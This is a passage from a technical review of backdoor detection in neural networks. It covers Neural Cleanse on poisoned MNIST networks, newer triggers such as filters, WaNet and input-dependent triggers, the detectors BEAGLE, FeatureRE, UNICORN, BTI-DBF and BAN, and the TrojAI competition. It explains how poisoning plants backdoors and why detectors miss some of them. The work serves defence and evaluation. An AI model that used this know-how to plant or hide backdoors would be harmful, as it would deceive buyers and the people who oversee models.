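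The type of trigger, by contrast, did not affect the number of training passes. Training stopped when performance on clean data stopped improving, and Karra and colleagues conclude that networks learn the ordinary task at the same rate whatever the trigger. A buyer who could watch the training would therefore learn nothing about the trigger from how long it took.

### How many Neural Cleanse found

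According to the paper's abstract, Neural Cleanse found an anomaly in about 18% of the networks. The results section breaks this figure down by placement and pattern.

| Networks | Average share flagged |
|---|---|
| Trigger in a fixed position | 19.61% |
| Trigger in a moving position | 14.13% |
| Reverse lambda | 20.59% |
| Random rectangle | 13.16% |

The paper's wording ties the 14.13% to moving reverse lambdas only, but that is probably a slip. The two placement figures average about 16.9%, and so do the two pattern figures, as they should if each pair divides up the same full set of networks. The abstract gives 18%, about one point higher, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

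The detailed results below give a better idea of how firm these numbers are. They are for a reverse lambda in a fixed position, without rotation and with a batch size of 64.

| Poisoning rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that passed | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Networks flagged | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In total, Neural Cleanse flagged 15 of 87 networks, or 17%. The groups are too small to show that the detector works at a poisoning rate of 20% and fails at 30%, though the results may suggest it. If the true detection rate were 17% throughout, a group of 15 would contain no flagged networks about 6% of the time, so we would expect several such groups among the 144. Among the larger groups, the best result was 8 of 15 networks flagged, for the same trigger with a batch size of 32 and half of the examples poisoned.

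The averages also seem to weight every configuration equally, however few networks passed. In one configuration with a moving, rotated lambda, only one network passed and Neural Cleanse flagged it, so that configuration counts as 100%. The weighting changes the gap between fixed and moving triggers. For reverse lambdas without rotation, averaging over configurations gives 19.6% for fixed triggers and 18.1% for moving ones, while counting networks gives 51 of 260 (19.6%) and 19 of 134 (14.2%).

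Neural Cleanse flagged 75 of 263 networks (28.5%) when a fixed lambda trigger was rotated, compared with 19.6% when it wasn't, a difference the paper does not discuss. This is surprising because Neural Cleanse looks for a single fixed pattern, which might make a rotated trigger harder to find. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is only one of many comparisons that the data allow.

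### Possible reasons for the low rate

Wang and colleagues had earlier tested Neural Cleanse on one backdoored MNIST network and one clean one, and it classified both correctly. Their backdoor made the network classify every digit as the target, whereas the backdoor in the 2020 experiment was source-specific, since the poisoned images were all 4s.

This could account for much of the drop, although Karra and colleagues don't suggest it. The basic form of Neural Cleanse needs a change that turns every other digit into a 5. A trigger that works only on 4s doesn't do that, so the mask for 5 may be no smaller than the masks for clean labels.

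Wang and his co-authors had found a source-specific backdoor in MNIST with a slower version that searches each pair of source and target labels. Karra and colleagues do not mention using that version.

The explanation assumes that the trigger had no effect on other digits, which is uncertain. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed that a trigger planted in one class can also cause images from other classes to be misclassified. They poisoned images from a single class of German traffic signs, about 0.5% of the training data. With the trigger added, the network classified 54.6% of images from across all classes as the target class. The network seems to have learned to recognise the trigger regardless of the sign behind it.

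The backdoors in the MNIST networks may also have been only partly source-specific, but the paper gives no success rate for the trigger on digits other than 4, so there is no way to tell. Even if the trigger did work on some other digits, Neural Cleanse might still have missed the backdoor. It keeps searching until its pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images, and a trigger that works on half of them falls far short.

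Moving the trigger is less likely to be a cause in itself, because a fixed mask can still set off a backdoor that responds to a mark anywhere in the picture. But the networks with moving triggers had lower success rates on triggered images, even among those that passed. A weakly learned trigger may need a larger mask to work on nearly every image.

### What the 18% can be compared with

A more basic problem is that all 2,160 networks had been trained on poisoned data, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate. The detection rate means little without one, because flagging 18% of the models at random would have produced the same figure.

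That possibility is not far-fetched for a network with ten labels. If the mask sizes of clean labels followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of crossing the detector's threshold. The chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.977¹⁰ ≈ 0.21.

On this assumption, Neural Cleanse would flag about one clean MNIST network in five, roughly the share of backdoored networks it flagged. The assumption may well be wrong, as it evidently was for the clean YouTube Face network, and the spread is hard to estimate from only ten numbers. Neural Cleanse did not flag the clean MNIST network that Wang and colleagues tried, but one network is too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 20% from one of 1%.

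The flags were probably not all accidental, because the share of networks flagged varied with the trigger much more than random false alarms should. Among networks with a reverse lambda, it ranged from about 10% for a moving mark with rotation to 28.5% for a fixed mark with rotation. The paper reports only whether Neural Cleanse found an anomaly, not which label it singled out. Without the labels, readers can't tell whether the detector was finding the backdoor, in which case the label would nearly always be 5, or whether the flags were spread over all ten digits.

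The experiment shows that the detector's success on one MNIST backdoor did not carry over to another family of MNIST backdoors. It can't show which change was responsible, because the source class was the same in all 144 configurations. Every network was poisoned through its data, so the results cover only one way of planting a backdoor. They are also limited to one data set of small greyscale digits, one network architecture and one detector. ABS or another method might have done better or worse on the same networks.

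Running the same 144 configurations with triggers on all ten digits, and adding a few hundred clean networks, would distinguish between most of these explanations. That would have been a separate project before the software existed, but now it would mainly take computing time.

### What came after

The developers later added an option for adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify deliberately perturbed images correctly. The documentation presents this as a way to reduce false positives, since a network trained this way has fewer trigger-like weaknesses of its own. TrojAI concedes that this sidesteps the harder problem of finding backdoors in "messier models", and lets users turn the option on or off. The models that buyers download are more likely to be messy, so a detector's results on adversarially trained networks may be too favourable.

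Other researchers soon included clean models, which the 2020 experiment lacked. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, generated 810 MNIST models with code provided by NIST and trained half of them on clean data. They also used models from the first TrojAI rounds, with both patches and colour filters as triggers. Their detector can be used without knowing which classes the trigger works on. It looks for neurons that push clean images towards a class other than the predicted one, raises their activation step by step, and records how quickly accuracy falls for each class. A second network, trained on many clean and backdoored models, uses this record to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

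Sikka and his co-authors report an improvement of about 10% over earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse. They don't search for a small patch, but they do assume that a reliable trigger is concentrated in a few neurons near the end of the network.

Ashcraft and Fendley went on to work on the TrojAI programme, whose test team also had to discard models. Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models, more than the number in the published test sets. Some had missed the accuracy requirements and others were surplus. To address the uncertainty about source classes, the team trained many networks in the image tests so that the trigger would change the answer only for the chosen class.

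Karra and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a network that chooses actions instead of classifying inputs. They trained an agent to play the Atari game Boxing from numbers in the game's memory, such as the clock, the score and the boxers' positions. The trigger shifted all of these numbers by a fixed amount, and they reversed the rewards whenever it was present in training. Over 100 games of each kind, the agent's mean reward was 52.22 without the trigger and −62.69 with it, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary games would have seen it play well.

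No ordinary game would produce those shifted numbers, so a simple check for impossible inputs might expose the trigger. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) used triggers that can occur in the unmodified game. In one of their environments, an agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava, and the trigger is a cross or T formed by the lava squares. The agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 attempts without the trigger, but walked into the lava in 94 of 100 when it saw the pattern.

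In another environment, four agents hunt a target that moves at random, and they succeed by surrounding it. The trigger is a situation in which the backdoored agent sees that it is one step away from completing the circle. After training, the agent often reached that point but did not complete the capture. A defender looking for a foreign patch or a strange input value would find neither, since both the lava pattern and the near-capture are part of the game. Ashcraft and Karra expected this to make such triggers harder to detect, but they did not run a detector on the agents.

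## New kinds of trigger and the broader searches they prompted, 2019 to 2024

Neural Cleanse and most other detectors of 2018 and 2019 looked for a small pattern that stays the same on every input. New attacks then used triggers that recolour a whole photograph, warp it slightly or differ from one photograph to the next. In response, researchers developed methods, including BEAGLE, FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN, that search a much wider range of possible triggers.

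A wider search still needs some limit. If a search can change a photograph freely, it can produce a picture of a cat, which a clean network will correctly label "cat". Neural Cleanse prevents this by penalising large changes. Each later method needed another way to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary change of content.

### Filters, warps and other new triggers

A photo filter alters every pixel, so it breaks the assumption that the trigger is small. Liu and colleagues tested ABS against two Instagram filters in 2019, and TrojAI later used several, including Nashville and Toaster. In a road-sign photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a mask of 0.3 at every pixel has a norm of about 15,000, compared with about 1,300 for a solid patch of 36 × 36 pixels. A penalty on large masks therefore steers the search away from the filter, even though the filter is the real trigger.

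WaNet, an attack from 2021, uses a slight, smooth bending of the picture as its trigger, which people can hardly notice. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) magnified the difference between a warped photograph and its original, and found that the changed pixels followed the outlines of objects. Even if the bend is the same every time, the pixels it changes depend on the picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. When the researchers ran Neural Cleanse on a network with this backdoor, the detector recovered a mask so large that it looked like an ordinary feature of the target class, and did not flag the network.

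Input-dependent triggers break the assumption that the trigger is the same for every input. In a 2020 attack usually abbreviated to IAD, each photograph gets its own trigger, which is not meant to work on any other. Neural Cleanse may then have no single pattern to find.

Clean-label poisoning breaks the assumption that poisoned training images have wrong labels, so checking the data for stop signs labelled "speed limit" won't reveal it. But a buyer who has only the finished network never sees the labels, so correct labels alone don't necessarily make the backdoor harder to detect. The form of the trigger still can. SIG, a clean-label attack, lays regular stripes over the whole photograph, and ABS missed 29 of 30 CIFAR-10 networks with this backdoor in tests by Cheng and colleagues.

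The trigger can also be an ordinary object. In the composite attack of 2020, it might be a truck that fills half of the picture. Such a picture can be an unedited photograph, so there is no foreign patch to find. Even if trigger inversion recovers something like a truck, the defender can't easily tell whether an attacker planted the association or the network learned it from ordinary photographs. Cheng and colleagues list the composite attack among those their method can describe, but they did not include it in the ten they tested. It is also missing from the main tests of FeatureRE, UNICORN and BAN, so these results provide little evidence about how well the methods handle natural objects as triggers.

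### Detectors that work on one attack and fail on another

Cheng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two versions of ABS on five kinds of backdoor. For each kind, they mixed 20 backdoored networks with 20 clean ones, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. The last row shows their own method, BEAGLE.

| Detector | Patch, all classes | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
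|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, patch setting | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, filter setting | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

A guesser's accuracy on 40 networks typically varies by about 0.08 in either direction by chance, so most of the lower figures in the first three rows are hard to distinguish from guessing.

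Karra and colleagues may have found a low detection rate in 2020 because all of their backdoors were source-specific, and the results for source-specific patches support this explanation. Neural Cleanse did well on patches that worked on every class but no better than guessing on patches that worked on only one. ABS scored 0.83 on the same networks because the version in this test scanned every pair of source and target labels.

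A detector can be limited to a narrow range of triggers. In its filter setting, ABS models the trigger as a linear change of pixel values. This describes the Nashville filter but not Toaster, so accuracy fell from 0.90 on Nashville to 0.60 on Toaster. On a network with a WaNet backdoor, the best "filter" that ABS could construct had an attack success rate of only 0.2.

A defender could run every known setting in turn and flag a network if any of them produced a working trigger. According to Cheng and colleagues, this was common practice, and it suited TrojAI because the organisers announced the types and sizes of triggers before each round. This approach doesn't help against a trigger nobody has described yet.

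### Learning from captured triggers

BEAGLE is modeled on the investigation of ordinary cyberattacks. If someone saves a few pictures that a network has strangely misclassified, an analyst can study them to learn what the trigger looks like. The analyst can then build a scanner that finds the same kind of backdoor in other networks.

The analysis begins by splitting each captured picture into a clean picture and a trigger. BEAGLE tries two ways of describing the trigger and keeps the one that works better. The first is the mask-and-pattern formula from Neural Cleanse, which covers patches, stripes and faint overlaid images. The second calculates each pixel of the altered picture from the 3 × 3 block of pixels around the same position in the original, using nine weights and a constant. For the Nashville filter, only the central weight matters, and it is the same at every position. For a warp,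 some of the weight falls on neighbouring pixels, and the weights vary across the picture.

The original clean picture is unknown, so BEAGLE generates a candidate with a network trained on ordinary photographs. It then adjusts the candidate and the trigger together until the backdoored network classifies the candidate correctly, adding the trigger changes the network's output to the target label, and the candidate with the trigger added closely matches the captured picture. The trigger must also work on other clean pictures.

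BEAGLE next groups similar triggers and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature f, such as the trigger's size or position. The resulting scanner is a trigger inversion with an extra penalty:

- 0 if f lies within about one standard deviation of μ
- δ·|f − μ| otherwise, where δ sets the strength of the penalty.

Triggers recovered from 20 TrojAI networks with polygon patches averaged 1,317 pixels in size, with a standard deviation of 284. The scanner therefore applied no penalty to masks between 1,033 and 1,600 pixels. If masks of 300 and 1,300 pixels both worked, Neural Cleanse would favour the smaller one, but this scanner would favour the larger because it is close to the size attackers used.

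The scanners in the table needed samples from only three backdoored networks of each kind. Adding the recovered triggers directly to pictures and running those pictures through other networks worked less well. Its accuracy was 0.55 to 0.60 on patches, since each network has its own patch. It was 0.80 or more on the two filters, probably because a named filter is much the same in every backdoored network.

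In a larger test, Cheng and colleagues used the same approach to improve Neural Cleanse on 92 networks with polygon triggers and 552 clean networks from TrojAI. Accuracy rose from 85.7%, the same score a detector would get by calling every network clean, to 94.3%. False positives fell from 85 to 21, but missed backdoors rose from 7 to 16. When they added filters and source-specific patches to the test, the original version of ABS caught 276 of 552 backdoored networks, and the version improved with BEAGLE caught 467. False positives rose from 34 to 44.

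To use BEAGLE, someone must already have noticed an attack and saved the evidence. For each sample network, Cheng and colleagues assumed that the defender had ten pictures with the trigger, about 100 clean pictures, the source and target labels, and a suitable generative network. A scanner built from patch samples found none of 20 WaNet backdoors, and one built from filter samples found two. BEAGLE can help contain a new kind of attack only after someone has caught it, so it can't protect the first victims.

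### Searching the network's activations

Other researchers tried to avoid describing the trigger by looking for its effect inside the network. In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) traced the neurons in each layer that contribute most to a prediction, a chain they called a neural path. They observed that clean pictures from different classes produce different paths, while pictures with the trigger produce similar ones.

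Their detector starts with the path of a clean image, or even of random noise, and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the neurons' contributions. Once the path stops changing, the detector calculates the change to the input that would activate that path. If this change makes the network give more than half of the test images the same label, the detector flags the network. The method requires no assumption about the trigger's size, and its designers report that it performed about twice as well as earlier methods on stealthy attacks. However, they assume that the network has only one trigger and one target. With several triggers, different starting points could lead to different paths.

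Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, used a network's activations to limit the search for a trigger. Their method, FeatureRE, is based on the fact that the trigger of any successful backdoor that works on all classes must produce the target label whatever else is in the picture. Some activations must therefore be able to determine the output regardless of the others.

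Suppose that a layer has just three neurons, with activations a₁, a₂ and a₃. The ordinary content of the picture determines a₁ and a₂, and the yellow square from the road-sign example sets a₃ to 8. The backdoored network then answers "speed limit" at (1, 5, 8), at (4, 2, 8) and at every other point where a₃ = 8. These points form a plane. In a real network with thousands of activations, the equivalent flat surface is a hyperplane, which Wang, Mei and colleagues write as

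H = {a : m·a = m·t}.

Here m is a mask that marks the neurons tied to the trigger, and t holds the values that the trigger gives them. If the trigger fixes several activations, H is strictly an intersection of hyperplanes. In networks with six different backdoors, including a patch, a filter, a warp and an input-dependent trigger, most triggered pictures produced similar values on the relevant neurons, while clean pictures did not.

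To search for the hyperplane, FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The part before the split, A, turns a picture into activations, and the part after it, B, turns activations into a label. A separate network F turns a clean picture into a candidate triggered one. Because F can learn many kinds of change, the trigger need not be a fixed pattern of pixels. For a candidate target y, the method looks for the F and m that minimise the classification loss

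ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t)),

where t is the average of m·A(F(x)) over the clean pictures. In other words, it takes the activations of a clean picture, replaces the masked ones with the trigger's typical values, and checks whether the network now answers y. The search has three limits:

- F(x) must stay close to x, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after the pictures have gone through preprocessing.
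- The masked activations must be nearly the same for every altered picture, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations.

Limiting the standard deviation keeps the altered pictures near a single hyperplane. The method flags the network if the recovered trigger has an attack success rate above 80%.

FeatureRE averaged 93% detection accuracy in the main tests, using ten clean pictures per class. On CIFAR-10, it detected all 20 networks with a BadNets trigger, 18 of 20 with a filter trigger, 18 of 20 with WaNet and 19 of 20 with an input-dependent trigger. K-Arm, a method related to Neural Cleanse that also searches for a small patch, detected all 20 BadNets networks, none with a filter trigger and two with an input-dependent trigger. FeatureRE also detected all ten networks with the SIG attack and eight of ten with another clean-label attack.

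FeatureRE can also try to repair a network by reversing the sign of every activation in the mask. In tests on filters, WaNet and input-dependent triggers, this reduced the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% and hardly affected clean accuracy. The tests did not include a plain BadNets patch.

FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65% against an attack designed to break the hyperplane property, although the attacked network also lost about seven points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary BadNets. The limit on how far F may change a picture is another weakness, because it assumes that attackers want their triggers to be hard to see. They may not care about this if nobody looks at the pictures.

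### Searching for the right transformation

In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader search than FeatureRE's, arguing that a trigger that looks complicated in one representation of a picture may be simple in another. For example, a filter that tints the whole picture changes every pixel, but if a transformation first separates colour from brightness, the filter might change only one of the resulting values at each position.

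UNICORN adds such a transformation, φ, to the Neural Cleanse formula for applying a mask m and a pattern p to a picture x:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p).

The formula transforms the picture with a function φ, applies the mask and pattern to the transformed picture, and transforms the result back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. Other choices of φ can represent filters, warps and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels as its trigger.

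The defender doesn't know which transformation suits the attack, so UNICORN searches for it at the same time as the mask and pattern. Two networks, P and Q, stand in for φ and its inverse. The method adjusts P, Q, m and p together to make the suspect network give the target label, within four limits:

- Q(P(x)) must be almost identical to x, so that Q really does reverse P.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed picture.
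- The triggered picture must look similar to the original, with a score above 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1.
- The activations tied to the trigger must produce the target label even when combined with the remaining activations of a different clean picture.

The last limit uses the same property as FeatureRE's hyperplane. In one series of tests, removing this limit lowered the recovered triggers' average attack success rate from 94.25% to 64.56%.

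The triggers UNICORN recovered had an average ASR of 95.60% across eight attacks and several network designs. On one CIFAR-10 network design, the trigger recovered for a patch attack had an ASR of 99.61% with UNICORN and 92.40% with Neural Cleanse. The gap was much wider for WaNet (99.95% against 61.90%) and BppAttack (99.33% against 55.83%).

The 95.60% figure measures how well the recovered triggers work on backdoored networks, so it isn't a detection rate. A search flexible enough to recover almost any trigger may also construct one for a clean network. Measuring how often that happens requires running the method on clean networks too.

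### Failures on older attacks

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN all repeat their search for different labels, which takes a long time if there are many. BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, begins with a single search that doesn't depend on the target. It looks for a mask that separates ordinary features from backdoor features by minimising

ℓ(y, B(m·a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·a)),

where a is the activations of a clean picture and y is its correct label. The activations inside the mask should give the right answer, and those outside it should give a wrong one. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter pictures so that the ordinary features change little and the supposed backdoor features change a lot.

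Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *BAN* that this formula doesn't limit the size of the mask. If m is 1 everywhere, the network keeps all the activations it needs for the right answer, and nothing is left outside the mask. With ten classes, an output based on almost nothing has the same loss as guessing, about ln 10, or 2.3. In a BadNets network with 8,192 activations in this layer, the mask had a norm of 8,054, so the "backdoor features" left outside it were almost empty and gave a loss of 2.17.

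Adding a penalty on the size of the mask let BTI-DBF flag many more backdoored networks. The original version flagged 5 of 20 BadNets networks, and the repaired version flagged 18. For Blend, a 2017 attack that lays a faint image over the whole photograph, the original flagged none of 20 networks and the repaired version flagged all of them.

Xu and colleagues used the repaired version in their main comparison, which covered three network designs trained on CIFAR-10. Their results, added together, show how many networks each detector flagged out of 60 of each kind.

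| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.6% | 72.5% | 78.6% | 86.4% | 97.2% |

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all did better than Neural Cleanse on the three newer attacks but worse on BadNets and Blend, the two oldest and simplest. A defender who switched from Neural Cleanse to one of them would have been more vulnerable to those two attacks.

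Neural Cleanse works on Blend even though Blend's trigger covers the whole picture, probably because the search only needs to find a smaller pattern with the same effect, as it did with the Trojaning Attack.

Overall accuracy overstates how well the newer methods worked. Five sixths of the networks had backdoors, so a detector that flagged every network would have scored 83.3%, higher than FeatureRE or UNICORN. UNICORN also flagged a third of the clean networks, which suggests that its flexible search often constructs triggers in networks that have no backdoor.

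Xu and colleagues attribute the failures on older attacks to weak backdoor features. They argue that newer attacks produce activations that are clearly different from ordinary ones, and that newer detectors rely on this difference. With the penalty on the mask's size in place, the activations outside the mask still gave the right answer for BadNets, with a loss of only 0.26, so the search had not isolated the backdoor. For BppAttack, the loss was 2.80, higher than guessing would give, which suggests that those activations pushed the network toward wrong answers.

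The evidence is less clear for WaNet and IAD, whose losses were 2.34 and 2.25. Their masks covered most of the layer, so the losses could also be due to how little was left outside the masks. The explanation best fits the contrast between BadNets and BppAttack.

### Disturbing the neurons

Xu and colleagues' method, BAN, gets extra information by disturbing the network's weights. For each neuron, it multiplies the weights by 1 + δ and the bias, a constant added to the neuron's input, by 1 + ξ. It chooses the values of δ and ξ, within a small limit, that most increase the network's loss on clean pictures.

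In a clean network, the resulting errors tend to spread over many labels. A backdoored network contains a shortcut to the target label, and disturbing the neurons on that shortcut is an efficient way to cause errors, so more of the misclassified inputs are assigned the target label. The method can detect this pattern without knowing what the trigger looks like.

The noise alone gave inconsistent results from one run to the next, so Xu and colleagues combined it with a mask. They find the mask by minimising

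ℓ(y, B(m·a)) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·a)) + λ·|m|,

which is the BTI-DBF formula with the missing penalty. They then run clean pictures through the disturbed network and keep only the activations outside the mask. In a clean network, removing the masked activations makes little further difference to accuracy. In a backdoored one, accuracy drops sharply, and most of the wrong answers are the target label. BAN flags the network if the answers are concentrated in this way.

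This helps with BadNets because the noise first makes the backdoor more active, so the detector no longer depends on how clearly the backdoor stands out in the activations of ordinary pictures. In the comparison, BAN flagged 59 of 60 BadNets networks and between 55 and 59 of 60 for each of the other attacks.

BAN needs access to the weights and some clean pictures. These tests used 1% of the training set, or 500 pictures for CIFAR-10. BAN doesn't repeat the search for every label, so it is faster. On one CIFAR-10 network design, it took 56 seconds, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. With 200 classes of larger photographs, it took about 19 minutes, compared with 97 for BTI-DBF.

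BAN flagged none of the 60 clean networks, but with so few tested, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. A rate that high would matter to someone scanning a large public repository where few models have backdoors. Xu and colleagues also report that BAN detected two attacks designed to make backdoor features resemble ordinary ones.

The same noise can help repair a network. Xu and colleagues retrained backdoored networks to give the correct labels with the noise present. Across five attacks, the average ASR fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. In their tests on the same networks, FeatureRE's repair reduced the ASR to nearly zero for WaNet and IAD, as its designers had found, but left it at 99.79% for BadNets, which the original repair tests had not included.

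### Tests in 2025 and 2026

All of these figures come from the methods' designers or their competitors, and most are for small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Later results are less favourable to BTI-DBF. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, but that for Blend it produced a pattern very different from the real one. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the original version of BTI-DBF flagged no Blend networks. The BadNets result looks better than theirs, but *REFINE* compares recovered patterns, while they counted flagged networks.

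*Checkerboard* (2026) describes a new clean-label trigger that covers the whole picture. BTI-DBF missed it in the paper's reported test, as did MM-BD, a detector that compares the network's largest possible confidence in each class.

REFINE presents a rival defence and *Checkerboard* a new attack, so both teams had a reason to show BTI-DBF failing. Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion in general more favourably, writing in January 2026 that it was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. They also noted that it takes a lot of computing.

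### What each search assumes instead

Each of these methods drops an assumption about the trigger and adopts another, usually about the network.

| Method | Assumption dropped | Assumption adopted |
|---|---|---|
| BEAGLE | The detector's designers know the form of the trigger in advance | New backdoors resemble ones that someone has already caught |
| CatchBackdoor | The trigger is small | There is one trigger and one target, and a single neural path leads to it |
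| FeatureRE | The trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels | The trigger fixes a few activations, which determine the label regardless of the rest |
| UNICORN | The trigger is simple when expressed in pixels | Some reversible transformation makes it simple, and its activations are separate from ordinary ones |
| BTI-DBF | The search must try each possible target | Backdoor features separate cleanly from ordinary ones |
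| BAN | The backdoor stands out clearly in the activations | Small disturbances of the weights push errors towards the target |

The newer assumptions are harder for a buyer to judge. A buyer can understand the older assumption that a trigger covers less than a fifth of the picture, even if they can't check it. But whether backdoor features separate from ordinary ones depends on the network, the attack and how the attacker trained the model. BadNets is one of the simplest attacks, yet its features were among the hardest to separate.

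Running several detectors would cover more assumptions but also produce more false positives. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, FeatureRE, UNICORN and the repaired BTI-DBF flagged 17%, 33% and 15% of clean networks. If these false positives were independent, a defender who ran all three and acted on any warning would flag about 53% of clean networks. Neural Cleanse and BAN would be a better pair on these figures, since neither flagged a clean network.

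Each method still assumes that clean networks lack the sign of a backdoor it looks for. This assumption can fail because of natural trojans, such as the antler patterns that ABS recovered from clean CIFAR-10 networks.

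## The TrojAI competition and whether detectors carry over, 2020 to 2024

From 2020, IARPA's TrojAI programme tested detectors from several research teams on models those teams had not seen. A test team from NIST and several research laboratories trained the models, ran the detectors and put the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside teams could also enter.

### How the competition worked

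The programme ran in rounds, each with its own clean and backdoored models, which the test team divided into three sets. The test team published the training set for competitors to build their detectors with, and scored each submission on a hidden test set. It also kept a holdout set to check whether competitors had tuned their detectors to the test set by submitting many versions. Competitors could submit about every 12 hours.

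Competitors sent in a program, and the test team ran it on computers with no internet connection. Reese and colleagues explain that people could have studied the test models by hand if given them, but the aim was a tool that works without an expert. Some rounds also had a time limit, such as ten minutes per model in the first object-detection round. To meet the target in an early round, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.345, half the score from answering 0.5 every time.

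| Rounds | Dates | Task of the models | Public training models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | June 2020 to February 2021 | Classify traffic signs | 1,000 to 1,104 |
| 5, 6 | March and April 2021 | Judge whether a text is positive | 1,656, then 48 |
| 7 | May 2021 | Find names in a text | 192 |
| 8, 15 | September 2021, August 2023 | Answer questions from a passage | 120 each |
| 9 | January 2022 | All three text tasks | 210 |
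| 10, 13 | August 2022, February 2023 | Detect objects in a picture | 144, then 121 |
| 11 | September 2022 | Classify images | 288 |
| 12, 17, 18 | December 2022 to February 2024 | Spot malware in PDFs, Android apps and network traffic | 120, 120, 48 |
| 14, 16 | July and August 2023 | Cross a grid without stepping into lava | 238, then 222 |

The test team released fewer training models over time to encourage more general detectors. In some later rounds, it released only one clean and one backdoored model.

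The triggers also became more varied. Some image triggers worked only in a certain position or colour, and a single network could have up to four triggers. In object detection, a trigger could make the model miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or put one in the wrong place. In one example, the model misses the zebra with the patch but detects the rest of the herd. In the text rounds, the triggers were words or short phrases.

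### Detectors trained on sample models

The public training models suited learned detectors. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) described an early one. The defender first trains many "shadow models", some clean and some backdoored, for the same task as the suspect model. The defender then trains another network, the meta-classifier, to distinguish clean from backdoored models by their outputs on the same set of inputs. These inputs start out random, and training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier to find those on which clean and backdoored models differ most.

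The method doesn't assume that the trigger is small or fixed. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* reports that the method also detects kinds of attack missing from the shadow models. But the defender must be able to train shadow models that resemble the suspect model, which takes suitable data and a lot of computing.

Weight analysis usually relies on a learned detector too. In the simplest version that Reese and colleagues describe, the detector lists all the parameters of a model in one long vector T and calculates the probability of a backdoor as

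p = 1/(1 + e^−(W·T + b)).

This is logistic regression. W has one coefficient for each parameter, b is a constant, and training sets W and b so that p is high for backdoored models and low for clean ones.

A network can have millions of parameters, while the training set contains a few hundred models at most. With so many coefficients, the regression could fit almost any set of labels by chance. The method therefore selects parameters in two steps:

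1. It trains a separate regression on each tensor (a block of parameters, such as the weights of one layer) and keeps the 25 tensors with the highest ROC-AUC.
2. Within those, it trains a regression on each single weight, scores the weight by |AUC − 0.5|, and keeps the best 1,000.

The score in the second step is the same for an AUC of 0.2 as for 0.8, because a weight that ranks models in reverse is just as informative once its sign is flipped.

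If the supplier fine-tuned a well-known public model (trained it further for a new task), the defender can first subtract the public model's weights. This leaves the change made by fine-tuning, where a backdoor is easier to see.

Networks trained from random starting weights are also hard to compare, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the numbers in T but not the network's behaviour. The 500th weight of one network therefore has nothing to do with the 500th weight of another. One remedy is to sort the weights within each tensor. The lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8), so the detector can compare them, but sorting discards each weight's original position.

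Sorting helped in some cases and hurt in others. The ROC-AUCs in the first three rows below are for models from a separate 2022 competition, trained from random weights, and those in the last two are for TrojAI models.

| Models | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
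| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The TrojAI models in these tests mostly started from public pre-trained networks, so their weights were already in a consistent order and sorting them only discarded useful information. To choose the right version, a buyer needs to know how the supplier trained the model. The 2022 competition figures are averages over several trials, but they are still rough because each trial tested only about 25 models per task.

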